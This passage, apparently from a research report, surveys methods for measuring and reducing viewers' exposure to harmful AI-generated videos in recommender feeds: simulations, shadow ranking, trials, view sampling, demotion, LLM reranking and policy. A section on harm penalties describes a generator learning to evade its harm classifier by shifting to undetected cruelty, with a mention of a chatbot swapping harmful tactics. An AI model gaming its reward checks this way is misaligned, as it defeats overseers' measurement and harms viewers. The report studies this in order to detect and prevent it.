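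A test also needs another system to compare against. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, so a more neutral comparison is a feed that shows posts in random order from topics the user has chosen, with a cap on posts per account.

The last choice is the time span, because an early gain can turn into a loss, as in Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms.

### Four measures

- **Prevalence** is the number of views of harmful items divided by the number of all views.
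- **Amplification** is the exposure share of a kind of item under the ranking being tested, compared with its share under the alternative. If cruel cartoons get 3% of views under one and 2% under the other, the ranking amplifies them by one percentage point, or 1.5 times.
- **Exposure of the most exposed 1%** is the average number of harmful views per day among the users who see the most.
- **Supply change** is the borderline share of new items now, minus the share at the start, with raters applying the same definition both times.

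Shares can mislead if a ranking also keeps people watching for longer, so a tester should report harmful views per user as well.

Chance inflates the measured exposure of the most exposed 1% of users. In the feed above, a user sees 3,000 videos a month, six of them harmful on average. Even if every user had the same risk, just under 1% would see 13 or more harmful videos in a month by chance. A tester can avoid this error by identifying the most exposed users in one month and counting their harmful views in the next.

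The table lists the main methods in the order a developer could use them.

| Method | What it estimates | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting model tests | Views that harmful outputs would get | Anyone with both test results and view predictions |
| Closed-loop simulation | How exposure might drift over many rounds | Anyone with a recommender and suitable data |
| Shadow ranking | What a new ranker would put on top today | The platform |
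| Randomized trial | The effect of a change over weeks | The platform, or outsiders with a browser extension |
| Long-term holdout | The effect over months or years | The platform |
| Rating sampled views | Prevalence | The platform |
| User survey | How many people recall a bad experience | The platform or a polling firm |
| Sock-puppet audit | What the feed shows to accounts with set habits | Outside researchers |
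| Data donation | What volunteers actually saw | Outside researchers, with users' help |

### Reweighting a model test

A developer who has already tested a generator can weight each output by the views it would probably get, instead of counting each one once:

estimated prevalence = predicted views of harmful outputs / predicted views of all outputs

Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are borderline, and the ranker predicts 300 views for each of those and 100 for each of the others. The borderline outputs make up 1% of the outputs tested but would get 2.9% of the views (3,000 of 102,000).

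The estimate is only as accurate as the view predictions, which are based on older videos and may be least accurate for new kinds of video. The prompts also need to resemble those of ordinary creators, so a set of hostile prompts is unsuitable. Because views are unevenly distributed, a few outputs can determine the result. If ten of the 1,000 outputs account for half of all predicted views, the test is about as precise as one with 40 equally weighted outputs.

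### Simulating the loop

Reweighting covers one round of ranking, while a closed-loop simulation runs many. The choices artificial users make in each round become training data for the next.

For *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built RecLoop to study whether feeds narrow over time. They compared two ordinary recommenders, which score each item, with two generative ones, which write out an item's code piece by piece. This type of generative recommender picks existing items rather than creating new ones.

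The simulation used Amazon data on office products and toys, with about 5,000 and 20,000 artificial users. A language model played each user, starting from a profile based on a real customer's purchases. Each of the 15 rounds had the same steps:

1. The recommender shows every user five products.
2. The user picks one, guided by the profile and recent choices.
3. The researchers add the pick to the user's history and retrain the recommender.

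Every fifth round, the language model also rewrote each profile to reflect what the user had been choosing.

Most feeds narrowed. Yang and colleagues measured how much two users' lists overlapped, on a scale where two lists of five products with two in common score 0.25. For office products, the average overlap in the last round was 0.223 with SASRec, an ordinary recommender, and 0.064 with OneRec, a generative one. They conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. For toys, however, OneRec ended at 0.057, slightly above both ordinary recommenders.

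Exposure also became more concentrated on popular products with all four recommenders. In TIGER, the other generative recommender, the ten most common opening codes accounted for 27.0% of the office products recommended in the first round and 86.6% in the last. A developer who checked only the final lists could miss how few broad groups of products the model still used.

RecLoop measured narrowing, not harm, and its catalogue never changed. To test an AI video feed, a developer would have to label borderline items and let a generator add new ones modelled on the items that did best in each round. The artificial users would also need to be able to leave. In RecLoop they had to pick one of the five products listed, however bad they were, so a recommender could not lose users by showing repellent items.

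The researchers ran each setting once and did not calibrate the artificial users against real behaviour on the same data. They advise against using the size of the effects to estimate real-world narrowing.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Tests with simulated users distinguish better recommenders from worse ones fairly well. In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had simulated users browse film pages, including the posters, under five recommenders. Ranking the recommenders by click rate gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy on real people's past choices, whichever language model simulated the users. But the click rates themselves varied widely between models. For the same film recommender, the rate was 29% with GPT-4o-mini, 45% with GPT-4o and 54% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A simulation like this might show which of two recommenders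 favours cruel cartoons, but it would be a poor guide to how many people would watch them.

Comparisons with live experiments are less reassuring. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026), two Amazon researchers simulated 67 past marketing tests with 1,000 artificial customers each. The simulations correctly predicted the direction of the effect 70% of the time. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 57% of the time, and the researchers estimate that repeating the real experiment would give the same direction only 69% of the time. They therefore don't treat the 70% as clear evidence of skill.

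The simulation also greatly overstated the size of the effects. Hut and Masoero corrected for this by having it predict how customers behaved before each test and comparing the predictions with their actual behaviour. In 16 of the tests, the correction cut the squared error by a factor of about 77. A platform could make the same correction for clicks, but for harm it would first need records of which users had been harmed.

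*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator whose artificial users have daily schedules, moods and budgets. It tracked the results of 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform better than three rivals did. When the researchers used it to choose a recommender's settings, real users viewed and liked more items. A simulation can therefore be accurate enough to help a company raise engagement, but that doesn't show that it can predict harm accurately.

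The errors are probably largest for the users who matter most, those who can't stop scrolling. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that when artificial users were told to be more active, with no change to their tastes, they began to accept films that didn't suit them and their satisfaction scores rose. In one simulator, very active users given mostly unsuitable films had a satisfaction score of 6.5, while inactive users given a much better list had a score of 3.2. Real heavy users of the same film site, however, tend to give lower ratings than light users. A simulation with this flaw could make compulsive users look like the ones most satisfied with a feed.

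There is further evidence that simulated users are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who were using AI assistants, and found the simulators too cooperative and positive, with too little realistic frustration. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) warns that language models' preference for accurate information may inflate simulated engagement with verified news. Similarly, simulated users might scroll past a false health clip that real users would keep watching.

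### Ranking in the shadows

A platform can test a new ranker before launch by running it in shadow mode. Each time a user opens the app, the old and new rankers sort the same candidate videos, but the user sees only the old ranker's order. Raters then judge a sample of each ranker's top 20 videos. If 3% of the new ranker's top videos are borderline, compared with 2% of the old one's, the new ranker is likely to increase exposure to borderline videos.

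Unlike a simulation, shadow mode uses real users, real histories and the current supply of videos. But it covers only the first step. If someone watched a cruel cartoon to the end, the new ranker might put three more on the next page. In shadow mode the person never sees the cartoon the new ranker picked, so the platform can't learn how they would have reacted.

### Trials and holdouts

In a randomized trial, or A/B test, the platform shows the new system to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. The tests that Hut and Masoero simulated measured clicks, and those on the food platform measured pages visited. A platform can measure harm the same way, by having raters judge a sample of each group's views, asking users about bad experiences, or counting how often they block and report.

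Serious harms are rare, so such trials have to be large. If 1% of users have a certain bad experience each month and a new ranker would cut that to 0.9%, a trial would need about 148,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. A large platform can easily find that many, but the browser-extension trials described earlier were far smaller.

A trial can also expose people to the harm it is meant to measure. Reducing borderline content in a random group's feeds is easier to justify than increasing it, but such a trial won't show what happens if the platform ranks more heavily by engagement.

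Most trials end after a few weeks, so platforms sometimes keep a small random group on the old system for a year or more. This long-term holdout can reveal slow effects, such as changes in taste or people tiring of the app. The results are misleading if the people who suffer most quit, because those who remain will look healthier than the group that started. The platform therefore has to count everyone it originally assigned and, if it can, survey those who left.

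### What a trial of individual users misses

Trials and holdouts usually assign individual users to one of two groups at random. That works if one user's feed doesn't affect another's, but feeds do affect each other when creators respond to views. Creators see one view count per video, which combines both groups. If engagement ranking makes cruel cartoons popular in one group, creators make more of them, and the new cartoons are available to both groups.

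Suppose borderline videos make up 1% of supply, and engagement ranking doubles whatever share of views they would otherwise get. Suppose also that a full launch would lead creators to raise the borderline share of supply to 3%, and a trial on half the users would lead them to raise it to 2%.

| | Neutral ranking | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the same ranking | 1% of views | 6% of views |
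| Half the users on each | 2% of views | 4% of views |

The trial measures a difference of two percentage points, but a full launch would cause a rise of five. A holdout has the same problem, because its members still see what creators make for everyone else.

A shared generator hides the effect in the same way. If the platform trains one generator on reactions from both groups, any new tendency the generator develops appears in both feeds, so comparing the feeds won't reveal it.

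One solution is to assign whole regions at random. If most people in a region watch local creators, audience and supply change together, and the platform can compare regions by the share of new videos that are borderline. The platform also needs two initially identical copies of the generator, each trained only on reactions from its own regions. Testers can later give both copies the same prompts and compare the results.

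This costs a lot of precision, because people in one region resemble each other. The usual correction divides the number of users by

1 + (users per region − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two users in the same region. With 20 regions of 50,000 users and ρ = 0.01, a million users are worth only about 2,000 independent ones. Measuring each region before the change and comparing trends helps. Videos also cross borders, so the difference between regions will usually understate the true effect.

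A platform could instead assign creators to different rankings, ranking some creators' videos by engagement and others' neutrally, then compare what they upload over the next three months. Because creators copy each other, it should assign whole groups that share a genre or an audience, so that all the fruit-drama accounts, for example, get the same ranking. This design measures how the supply of videos responds, but it can exaggerate the effect on exposure, because one group may gain views that the other loses.

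### Sampling views, as YouTube does

After launch, a platform can estimate prevalence by having people rate a random sample of views. YouTube publishes such an estimate, the violative view rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the estimated proportion of video views in a quarter that violate YouTube's rules, excluding spam. Sampling views instead of videos makes a video with a million views a million times as likely to enter the sample as a video with one view.

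For a simple random sample, the number of views needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the prevalence, d is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate a prevalence of 0.2% to within 0.05 percentage points, p is 0.002 and d is 0.0005, which gives about 30,700 views.

YouTube can sample fewer views because it sorts them by risk first. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review by the statistician Arnold Barnett that Google commissioned and paid for, explains the method. A classifier scores videos, and YouTube divides views into four bands of risk plus a group with no score. It samples the riskier bands more heavily, then weights the results to match each band's true share of views. In Barnett's worked example, the riskiest band has 1% of the views but supplies 6.4% of the sample. He calculates that about 18,000 views sampled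 this way would give the same precision as 30,700 sampled without sorting by risk.

YouTube estimated that 0.18% of views in the first quarter of 2021 were of violating content, give or take 0.01 percentage points. That margin covers only random sampling error. Barnett judged the sampling sound but did not assess the raters or have access to the underlying data, and rater errors can greatly distort the estimate when the harm is rare. Suppose 0.2% of views are violating, and raters miss 20% of those and wrongly flag 0.1% of the others. They would report a prevalence of 0.26%, and nearly four in ten of the views they flagged would be harmless. A larger sample wouldn't correct this, so the platform needs to have experts re-rate some of the views.

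AI raters would make large samples cheaper to review. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it has begun using AI to help measure prevalence. But an AI rater may miss the same harmful content as the safety filter. If both models fail to recognise a new style of staged cruelty, videos in that style get through and the measured prevalence stays low.

The violative view rate also changes when the rules change. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that stricter rules on gambling content in early 2025 slightly raised the rate, although viewers may have been watching the same videos as before. A platform can separate the effect of new rules from changes in what people watch by having raters apply both the old and new rules for a while.

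Test results also depend on how a view is defined. In August 2026 YouTube announced that it would count views the same way across video formats, which would probably raise public totals, according to *YouTube public view counts will likely get higher starting next week* (Washenko, 2026). If most people swipe away from a gory clip within a second, the clip will make up a larger share of views when every start counts than when only views of ten seconds or more do. Testers need to settle on one definition before they compare two feeds or two years.

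The violative view rate counts only views of videos that break the rules, which is its main limit for borderline content. The strawberry cartoon would not raise the rate, however many people watched it. The same sampling could measure borderline views if raters could also mark a video as borderline, although they would probably disagree more often.

### Asking users

Surveys can detect harm that no rule covers. A platform might ask a random sample of users whether they saw anything in the past week that upset them, what it was, and whether they had tried to avoid it. Teenagers who saw 500 videos about thin people's meals might report feeling worse about their bodies even if raters approved every video.

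Survey answers depend on what people remember and on who replies. A survey inside the app also misses people who have stopped using it. The most serious gap, as with user reports, is harm that people don't notice. For health claims, it would therefore be better to ask viewers what they now believe about their medicine than how they felt about the clip.

### Tests from outside the platform

Outside researchers can't sample views or assign rankings, but sock-puppet audits let them set an account's age, location and habits, which is impossible with real users.

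The best recent designs compare accounts that differ in only one respect. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik et al., 2026) paired accounts posing as minors with adult accounts that had the same interests and compared the advertising each received on TikTok. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel et al., 2026) introduced a way to clone a TikTok account by replaying its viewing history to the platform. The researchers could then have one copy skip videos on a topic and another mark them "Not Interested", and attribute any later difference to that choice. An auditor could test borderline content the same way, by having one clone linger on cruel cartoons while the other scrolls past.

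Audits can mislead if the platform doesn't profile the test accounts as intended. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026), test accounts first watched partisan videos passively, which barely changed their feeds. Searching for partisan channels worked better, but only 17 of the 20 accounts that did so passed a check that TikTok was recommending them videos of the intended leaning. Without that check, the failures could have looked like evidence that TikTok doesn't personalise. The device may also matter. Kaplan and colleagues note that most earlier audits used TikTok's website, though about two-thirds of its traffic comes from mobile devices.

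Even a perfect audit with scripted accounts can't estimate prevalence, because nobody knows how many real users behave like those accounts. To estimate it, researchers can ask people to donate their viewing histories, which are the best outside evidence of what individuals see. But volunteers may differ from other users, and people ashamed of what they watch are unlikely to donate. The platform may also have deleted the worst videos before researchers look them up, leaving only dead links.

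Data donation studies usually have too few participants to study the most exposed users. Yan and Wu cite a study of 347 TikTok users, in which the top 1% is three or four people. A study would need 10,000 donors to have 100 people in the top 1%. Donated histories also show what the feed served but not what another ranking would have served, so they measure exposure, not amplification.

### A test plan for an AI video feed

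Suppose a company plans a feed that mixes AI-generated videos with filmed ones and wants to know whether it will spread staged cruelty. If cruel videos are common in the feed, the cause could be the generator, the ranking or both. To find out which, the company can randomly assign users to four versions of the feed. The percentages below are invented and show the share of views that go to cruel videos.

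| | Neutral ranking | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made videos | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Generated videos | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Under neutral ranking, the share of cruel content is 0.5% with human-made videos and 1.0% with generated ones. Engagement ranking multiplies the share for human-made videos by 1.6. If the two effects were independent, generated videos under engagement ranking would reach 0.5% × 2 × 1.6 = 1.6%. The actual share is 2.4%, or 1.5 times as high, so the ranking favours cruelty more strongly when the videos are generated. Testing either part alone would miss this extra effect, and a better filter alone would not remove it.

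The full plan could run as follows:

1. **Write down the definitions.** Raters sort videos into prohibited, borderline and neither. A view counts after two seconds. The neutral ranking is a random order within each user's chosen topics, with the same cap on posts per account in all four versions. The company also decides which results would stop the launch.
2. **Test without users.** Reweight the generator's test results by predicted views, run the simulation with several different language models as users, and put the engagement ranker in shadow mode. Fix any large problem before going on.
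3. **Run the four versions for four weeks.** Draw the videos from fixed pools with the same mix of topics and lengths. Raters should not know which ranking a view came from. Detecting an extra effect as large as the one in the table would take about 22,000 rated views per version for an 80% chance of success, preferably from that many different users.
4. **Follow the most exposed users.** Use a classifier, checked against the raters, to count each user's cruel videos. Pick out the top 1% in the first two weeks and measure their exposure in the last two. Survey users in all four versions, including those who leave.
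5. **Test the supply for six months.** Assign whole regions to engagement or neutral ranking, with a separate copy of the generator for each. Every month, rate a random sample of new videos, mixed with some from the first month to reveal any drift in the raters' standards.
6. **Keep measuring after launch.** Hold back 1% of users on neutral ranking, sample views every day, and give outside auditors enough access to check the published figures.

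Step 3 holds the supply of videos fixed to separate the generator's effect from the ranker's. Step 5 lets the supply change, so it is the only step before launch that tests, with real people, whether creators and the generator learn to make more cruel videos because cruelty gets views. It is the slowest and least precise step, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to skip it.

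## Which changes to the loop reduce harm?

People see less borderline content when a platform demotes it, and persistent users can get a similar reduction by using a feed's own controls. There is much less evidence that either change reduces harm, and no published trial appears to have tested them on AI-generated posts specifically.

Interventions can also help identify causes. If a platform changes only one part of the loop and people then see less cruelty, that part mattered. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X tested ranking this way by moving hostile posts down the feed without changing which posts existed. A successful demotion shows that ranking controls exposure, but not that the earlier ranking had amplified the demoted content. If YouTube demoted knitting videos, for example, people would watch less knitting even if the recommender had never favoured it.

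### YouTube's demotion of borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake cures for serious illnesses. The videos stayed on the site. The company expected the change to affect less than 1% of its content.

YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, from December 2019, describes how the company finds borderline videos. Outside evaluators judge videos using public guidelines, with up to nine opinions on each video, and doctors advise on videos about medical treatments. YouTube trains models on these judgments and applies the models across the site.

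YouTube reported that after more than 30 changes, the time Americans spent watching borderline content recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70% on average. It compared four weeks in September and October 2019 with the level in January. The company did not release the underlying figures, such as how much time people still spent on these videos, according to a Washington Post report in the South China Morning Post.

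The 70% drop also applies only to watch time from those recommendations. If they had accounted for 60% of borderline watch time and the rest stayed the same, total borderline watch time would have fallen by 42%. If YouTube used the same models to demote videos and to measure the result, the figure also leaves out any borderline videos the models missed.

In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), YouTube set a goal of keeping views of borderline content that come from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. It also denied that such content is more engaging on average, which contradicts what Zuckerberg wrote about Facebook. As evidence, it said that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than others, and that watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months after it demoted tabloid-style videos.

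Neither figure measures the engagement ratio r. A video that YouTube rarely recommends will get few views however strongly its viewers react. The rise in watch time is better evidence, but it measures total viewing, not how people reacted to each borderline view. Both companies could be right if a small group of people engages heavily with borderline content and most people avoid it.

YouTube's plans for AI content in 2026 rely on other tools. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, made reducing "AI slop" a priority for the year, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling 'AI Slop' Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). C21Media's *YouTube CEO Neal Mohan admits rise of 'AI slop'* reports that YouTube planned to do this with the systems it uses against spam and clickbait. YouTube has also tightened its rules on which repetitive, mass-produced videos can earn advertising money, according to Axios'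 *Clean your feed* (2026).

Cutting off that money could reduce the supply of such videos, but it would have less effect on people who plan to sell the account once it has enough followers. These measures also target low quality and repetition, so they could miss a polished, original clip of a synthetic doctor.

### Meta's personalised demotion

Meta's *Recommendation Guidelines* (2020) set out a similar principle, that the company would allow some content but not recommend it. Meta has since replaced its general demotion with a personalised one, which makes suggestive photos, profanity, borderline hate speech and gory images less visible "for those who prefer not to see it".

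Demoting borderline posts for users who prefer not to see them may reduce total exposure only modestly. Suppose 30% of users have this preference, and demotion removes 70% of the borderline posts they would have seen. If everyone started with the same exposure, the total would fall by 21%. It would probably fall by less, because people who dislike these posts are likely to have seen fewer of them to begin with.

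According to its change log, Meta also stopped demoting borderline vaccine content in June 2023. In July 2025 Meta removed 14 guidelines, including those on suspiciously viral posts and unsafe reporting about suicide. It didn't explain most of these removals, so it is unclear whether the demotions ended or continued in another form.

Meta's *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026) describes a default setting for teenagers that is modelled on film ratings and does not rely on stated preferences. Instagram hides sexually suggestive and graphic content from teenagers or does not recommend it to them. This is a crude way to adjust a feed to a vulnerable group, but it requires only the user's age.

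### Meta's rule on unlabelled AI content

On 2 December 2026 Meta made realistic AI-generated content ineligible for recommendations on Instagram and Facebook unless it carries an AI label. Unlabelled posts stay up. The rule covers images, video and audio that people could reasonably mistake for authentic recordings, according to *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026). Cartoons, other clearly stylised material and minor AI edits are exempt.

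Meta previously required labels on realistic video and audio but not on still images. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reports that the new rule extended this requirement to photorealistic images and took effect immediately.

When Meta detects an unlabelled post, it limits the post's reach and tells the creator. The creator can become eligible again by adding the label or requesting a review. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook will restrict a whole profile or Page if its owner repeatedly fails to label posts. Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person must also carry an "AI-generated" tag.

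Instagram had introduced a similar rule for profiles about three months earlier, as TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026) reported. When Instagram launched its voluntary label for AI creators in May, it said the label would not affect distribution, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. By September, profiles with an AI persona needed the label to keep being recommended.

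The rule targets deception, so it does little about borderline content. Instagram said that labelling a post would not alone reduce its visibility. A realistic AI video of someone locking an elderly woman out in the snow could regain its reach as soon as the creator labelled it, unless it broke another rule. The strawberry version needs no label. Labels might lower r if viewers engage less with a scene they know is fake, but Meta has not published data on this.

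Enforcement may also be weak. Instagram relies on creators' disclosures and on signals embedded in files, and acknowledges that automated detection misses some posts. Few of the AI posts that AI Forensics found on Instagram in 2025 had labels. Harrison Dupré questions whether Meta will enforce the rule effectively, and notes that staff described its shift to automated moderation as a "mess", which Meta disputes.

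Instagram (2026) applies the same penalty to accounts that mainly re-upload other people's photos. Someone with an image generator might avoid this rule by making a new version of a popular picture instead of copying it.

### Reranking with language models

*Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (Oak, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could move harmful videos down a list. GPT-3.5 Turbo read descriptions of two videos at a time and judged which one, if either, was harmful. Each video got a point whenever the model judged it harmful, and the videos with the fewest points went to the top.

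The researchers used 12,511 YouTube videos that earlier work had labelled for harms such as hate, clickbait and sexual content. They drew random lists of 20 videos in which 10% to 50% were harmful, with 100 lists at each level of harm. To score a list, they gave each position half the weight of the one above it, so the first few videos mattered most. A score of 1 means all the harmful videos are at the bottom, and 0 means they are all at the top. For example, a list with two harmful videos, one in first place and one in last, scores 0.33.

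Reranking with a prompt that defined harm raised the average score from about 0.87 to 0.95 when 10% of videos were harmful, and from about 0.49 to 0.74 when 50% were. If people's attention really did halve with each position, about a quarter of it would still go to harmful videos in the 50% case.

The language model outperformed two established filters, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation tool, and its advantage grew as harmful videos became more common. Its score fell by about 23% from the easiest lists to the hardest, compared with 42% for Perspective and 39% for OpenAI's tool. Mistral-7B came within about 10% of GPT-3.5, but Llama 2 did worse than OpenAI's tool. On a set of toxic comments, the method did about as well as the filters.

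The test conditions were far from those of a working feed. The lists started in random order, so the experiment did not test the method on lists already ranked for engagement. No users took part, so Oak and colleagues could not measure lost engagement or any change in harm. The model read only text, so it might miss the harm in a cruel cartoon with a cheerful description. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 380 judgments for a list of 20, which would be expensive on a large platform.

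### Adjusting a feed to a user's vulnerability

The same film may be harmless to most people and dangerous to someone who is thinking about suicide. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose a method called RankAid that changes the ranking only for vulnerable users:

score = max(0, relevance − α × v × risk + β × v × benefit)

Relevance is the recommender's prediction that the user will like the item, and v is the user's vulnerability, from 0 to 1. Risk and benefit measure how much the item might worsen or ease a crisis. The researchers set the weights α and β to 0.2.

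Suppose a bleak thriller has a relevance of 0.8, a risk of 0.8 and a benefit of 0.2, and a gentle comedy has a relevance of 0.65, a risk of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.8. For a user with no vulnerability, the thriller ranks first, by 0.8 to 0.65. For a user in an extreme crisis, the thriller's score falls to 0.68 and the comedy's rises to 0.79.

The researchers tested RankAid on the MovieLens 1M database of film ratings. A language model classed 18% of the films as harmful based on their titles, genres and synopses. With an ordinary recommender, harmful films made up 9.2% of users' top ten recommendations. At a vulnerability of 0.56 or more, RankAid reduced that share to zero.

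It also made the recommendations less accurate. At maximum vulnerability, a measure of how near the top the system placed films the user rated highly fell by almost a third, from 0.220 to 0.150, though Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues consider this acceptable. Films labelled as therapeutic rose from 53% to 97% of recommendations, which would leave someone in a crisis with very little else to watch.

The fall to zero is less impressive than it looks, because the same language model supplied the risk scores and classified films as harmful. The simulation also left out people in crisis and changes in people's tastes, and Chee and colleagues' work shows why ignoring those changes can be a mistake.

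RankAid also treats each user's vulnerability as known, but in practice platforms would have to infer this very private information. Suppose 1% of users are in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. About 85% of the people it flags would not be in crisis, yet they would all get the altered feed. Anyone in crisis whom the detector missed would be left in danger with an ordinary feed.

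### A harm limit in the generator's reward

Reranking changes which videos people see, but if a platform trains its generator on engagement, it may also need to change what the generator learns to make. A simple approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward = engagement − λ × harm

The weight on harm, λ, is hard to choose. Suppose a cruel video scores 0.9 for engagement and 1 for harm, while a mild one scores 0.6 and 0. If λ is 0.2, the cruel video's total is 0.7 and the mild one's is 0.6, so training still favours the cruel video.

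A developer can instead set a limit on the share of harmful videos and let the penalty adjust. After each round of training,

new λ = max(0, old λ + step × (measured harm rate − limit))

If the limit is 1%, the measured rate is 5% and the step is 5, λ rises by 0.2 a round. Starting from zero, it reaches 0.4 after two rounds. The cruel video's reward is then only 0.5, and training begins to favour the mild one. The penalties in Kuaishou's ad system already adjust during training in a similar way.

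This method keeps harm near the limit but doesn't eliminate it. Once the measured rate drops below 1%, λ falls again, and training can drift back towards cruel videos until the rate returns to the limit. The limit also applies to an average, so a developer would need separate limits for different groups of users to protect a minority who receive most of the harmful videos.

A larger problem is that the formula relies on a classifier to measure harm. Suppose the classifier detects 80% of cruel videos that show blood but only 20% of those that don't. If 5% of the generator's videos are cruel and bloody, the measured rate is 4%, and the penalty rises. If the generator switches to cruel videos without blood, the measured rate falls to 1% and the penalty stops rising, although 5% of the videos are still cruel.

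The constraint rules out only the cruelty that the classifier recognises, so the generator can switch to cruelty that it misses. When Williams and colleagues filtered their booking chatbot's training data, the chatbot similarly replaced one harmful tactic with another. A yes-or-no classifier makes this easier, because a video just below its cut-off gets no penalty. Using the classifier's score as the penalty would remove the cut-off, but the generator could still learn to lower the score without making its videos less cruel.

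Developers can reduce the problem by having people rate new outputs after every round and retraining the classifier on those ratings. They can also measure harm with a second classifier that isn't used to train the generator. If harm falls according to the first classifier but not the second, the generator has probably learned to evade the first one.

### What users can change themselves

According to Meta, Instagram lets users hide posts, pause suggested posts, filter out certain words and adjust how much sensitive content it recommends. Axios advises YouTube users to actively clean up their feeds, because the platform treats passive watching as a sign that they want more of the same.

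Kaplan and colleagues used their cloned TikTok accounts to test how well such controls work. In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from the share on accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking.

The researchers then ran the experiment five times for each of three topics, with 200 videos in each phase. In the last phase, some accounts went back to watching the topic. A relapse means these accounts received significantly more videos on the topic than accounts that kept rejecting it.

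| Topic | Share of feed after showing interest | Share without showing interest | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The "Not Interested" button works, usually better than skipping. But users have to open the Share menu or press and hold on a video to find it, and the test accounts used it far more consistently than most people would. A relapse is sometimes harmless, since someone who starts watching cooking videos again probably wants more of them. But showing more betting videos could harm a person who is trying to stop betting and watches some one evening.

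TikTok also has a setting for AI-generated content, which the audit did not test. It can only reduce the videos that TikTok recognises as AI-generated. If a quarter of a feed is AI-generated and TikTok recognises half of it, removing every recognised video would still leave about 14% of the feed AI-generated. The setting would also remove harmless AI videos but not filmed cruelty. The people who engage most with cruel cartoons may be the least likely to turn it on.

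### What the changes cost

Changes that reduce harm may only slightly lower engagement across a platform as a whole. YouTube's watch time rose after it demoted tabloid-style videos, and the company says advertisers avoid much borderline content. It has also accepted a larger loss on a single measure, when views immediately fell by 20% after it added watch time to its ranking in 2012. But these are YouTube's own figures, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on social media.

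Platforms also demote some posts by mistake, which harms the people who made them. Suppose 1% of videos are borderline, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. More than half of the demoted videos would then be ordinary. Their creators could lose income and not easily be able to explain why.

Pole-dancing creators surveyed in a study reported by LSE said Instagram's Account Status tool, which is supposed to tell users about such restrictions, was opaque, ineffective and discriminatory. The survey covers a group whose work often comes close to breaking the rules on sexual content, so it can't show how common wrongful demotion is. But it does suggest that a right to appeal may not help people much if they don't understand why they lost their audience.

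Meta's labelling rule creates a similar risk for photographers. In 2024 the company put "Made with AI" labels on photographs that AI tools had barely altered, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024). Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects the new enforcement to produce more false positives, and Instagram says its systems "may not always get this right". A photographer whose work is wrongly flagged now loses recommendations until a review succeeds. Labelling a genuine photograph as AI-generated may be quicker than waiting for a review, but it would make the labels less reliable for everyone else.

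## Who can require or carry out such tests?

The European Commission has the clearest power to examine a generator, filter and recommender together. In the United States, state attorneys general have secured an independent auditor for parts of Meta's service to teenagers. The UK's regulator, Ofcom, can ask platforms how their ranking affects safety. None of them appears to have made a platform publish how much its ranking amplifies AI-generated content.

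### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and X. At least once a year, each platform must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, public health or mental well-being. The assessment must cover the effects of the platform's recommender and moderation. Platforms must also assess these risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. They must then reduce the risks they find, for example by testing and changing their recommenders.

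These duties apply to the whole service, so a platform that builds a generator into its app should also consider how its feed ranks the generator's videos. A feed that showed a child hundreds of cartoons like the strawberry one might be a systemic risk, even though the cartoon is legal and a single viewing would hardly be such a risk.

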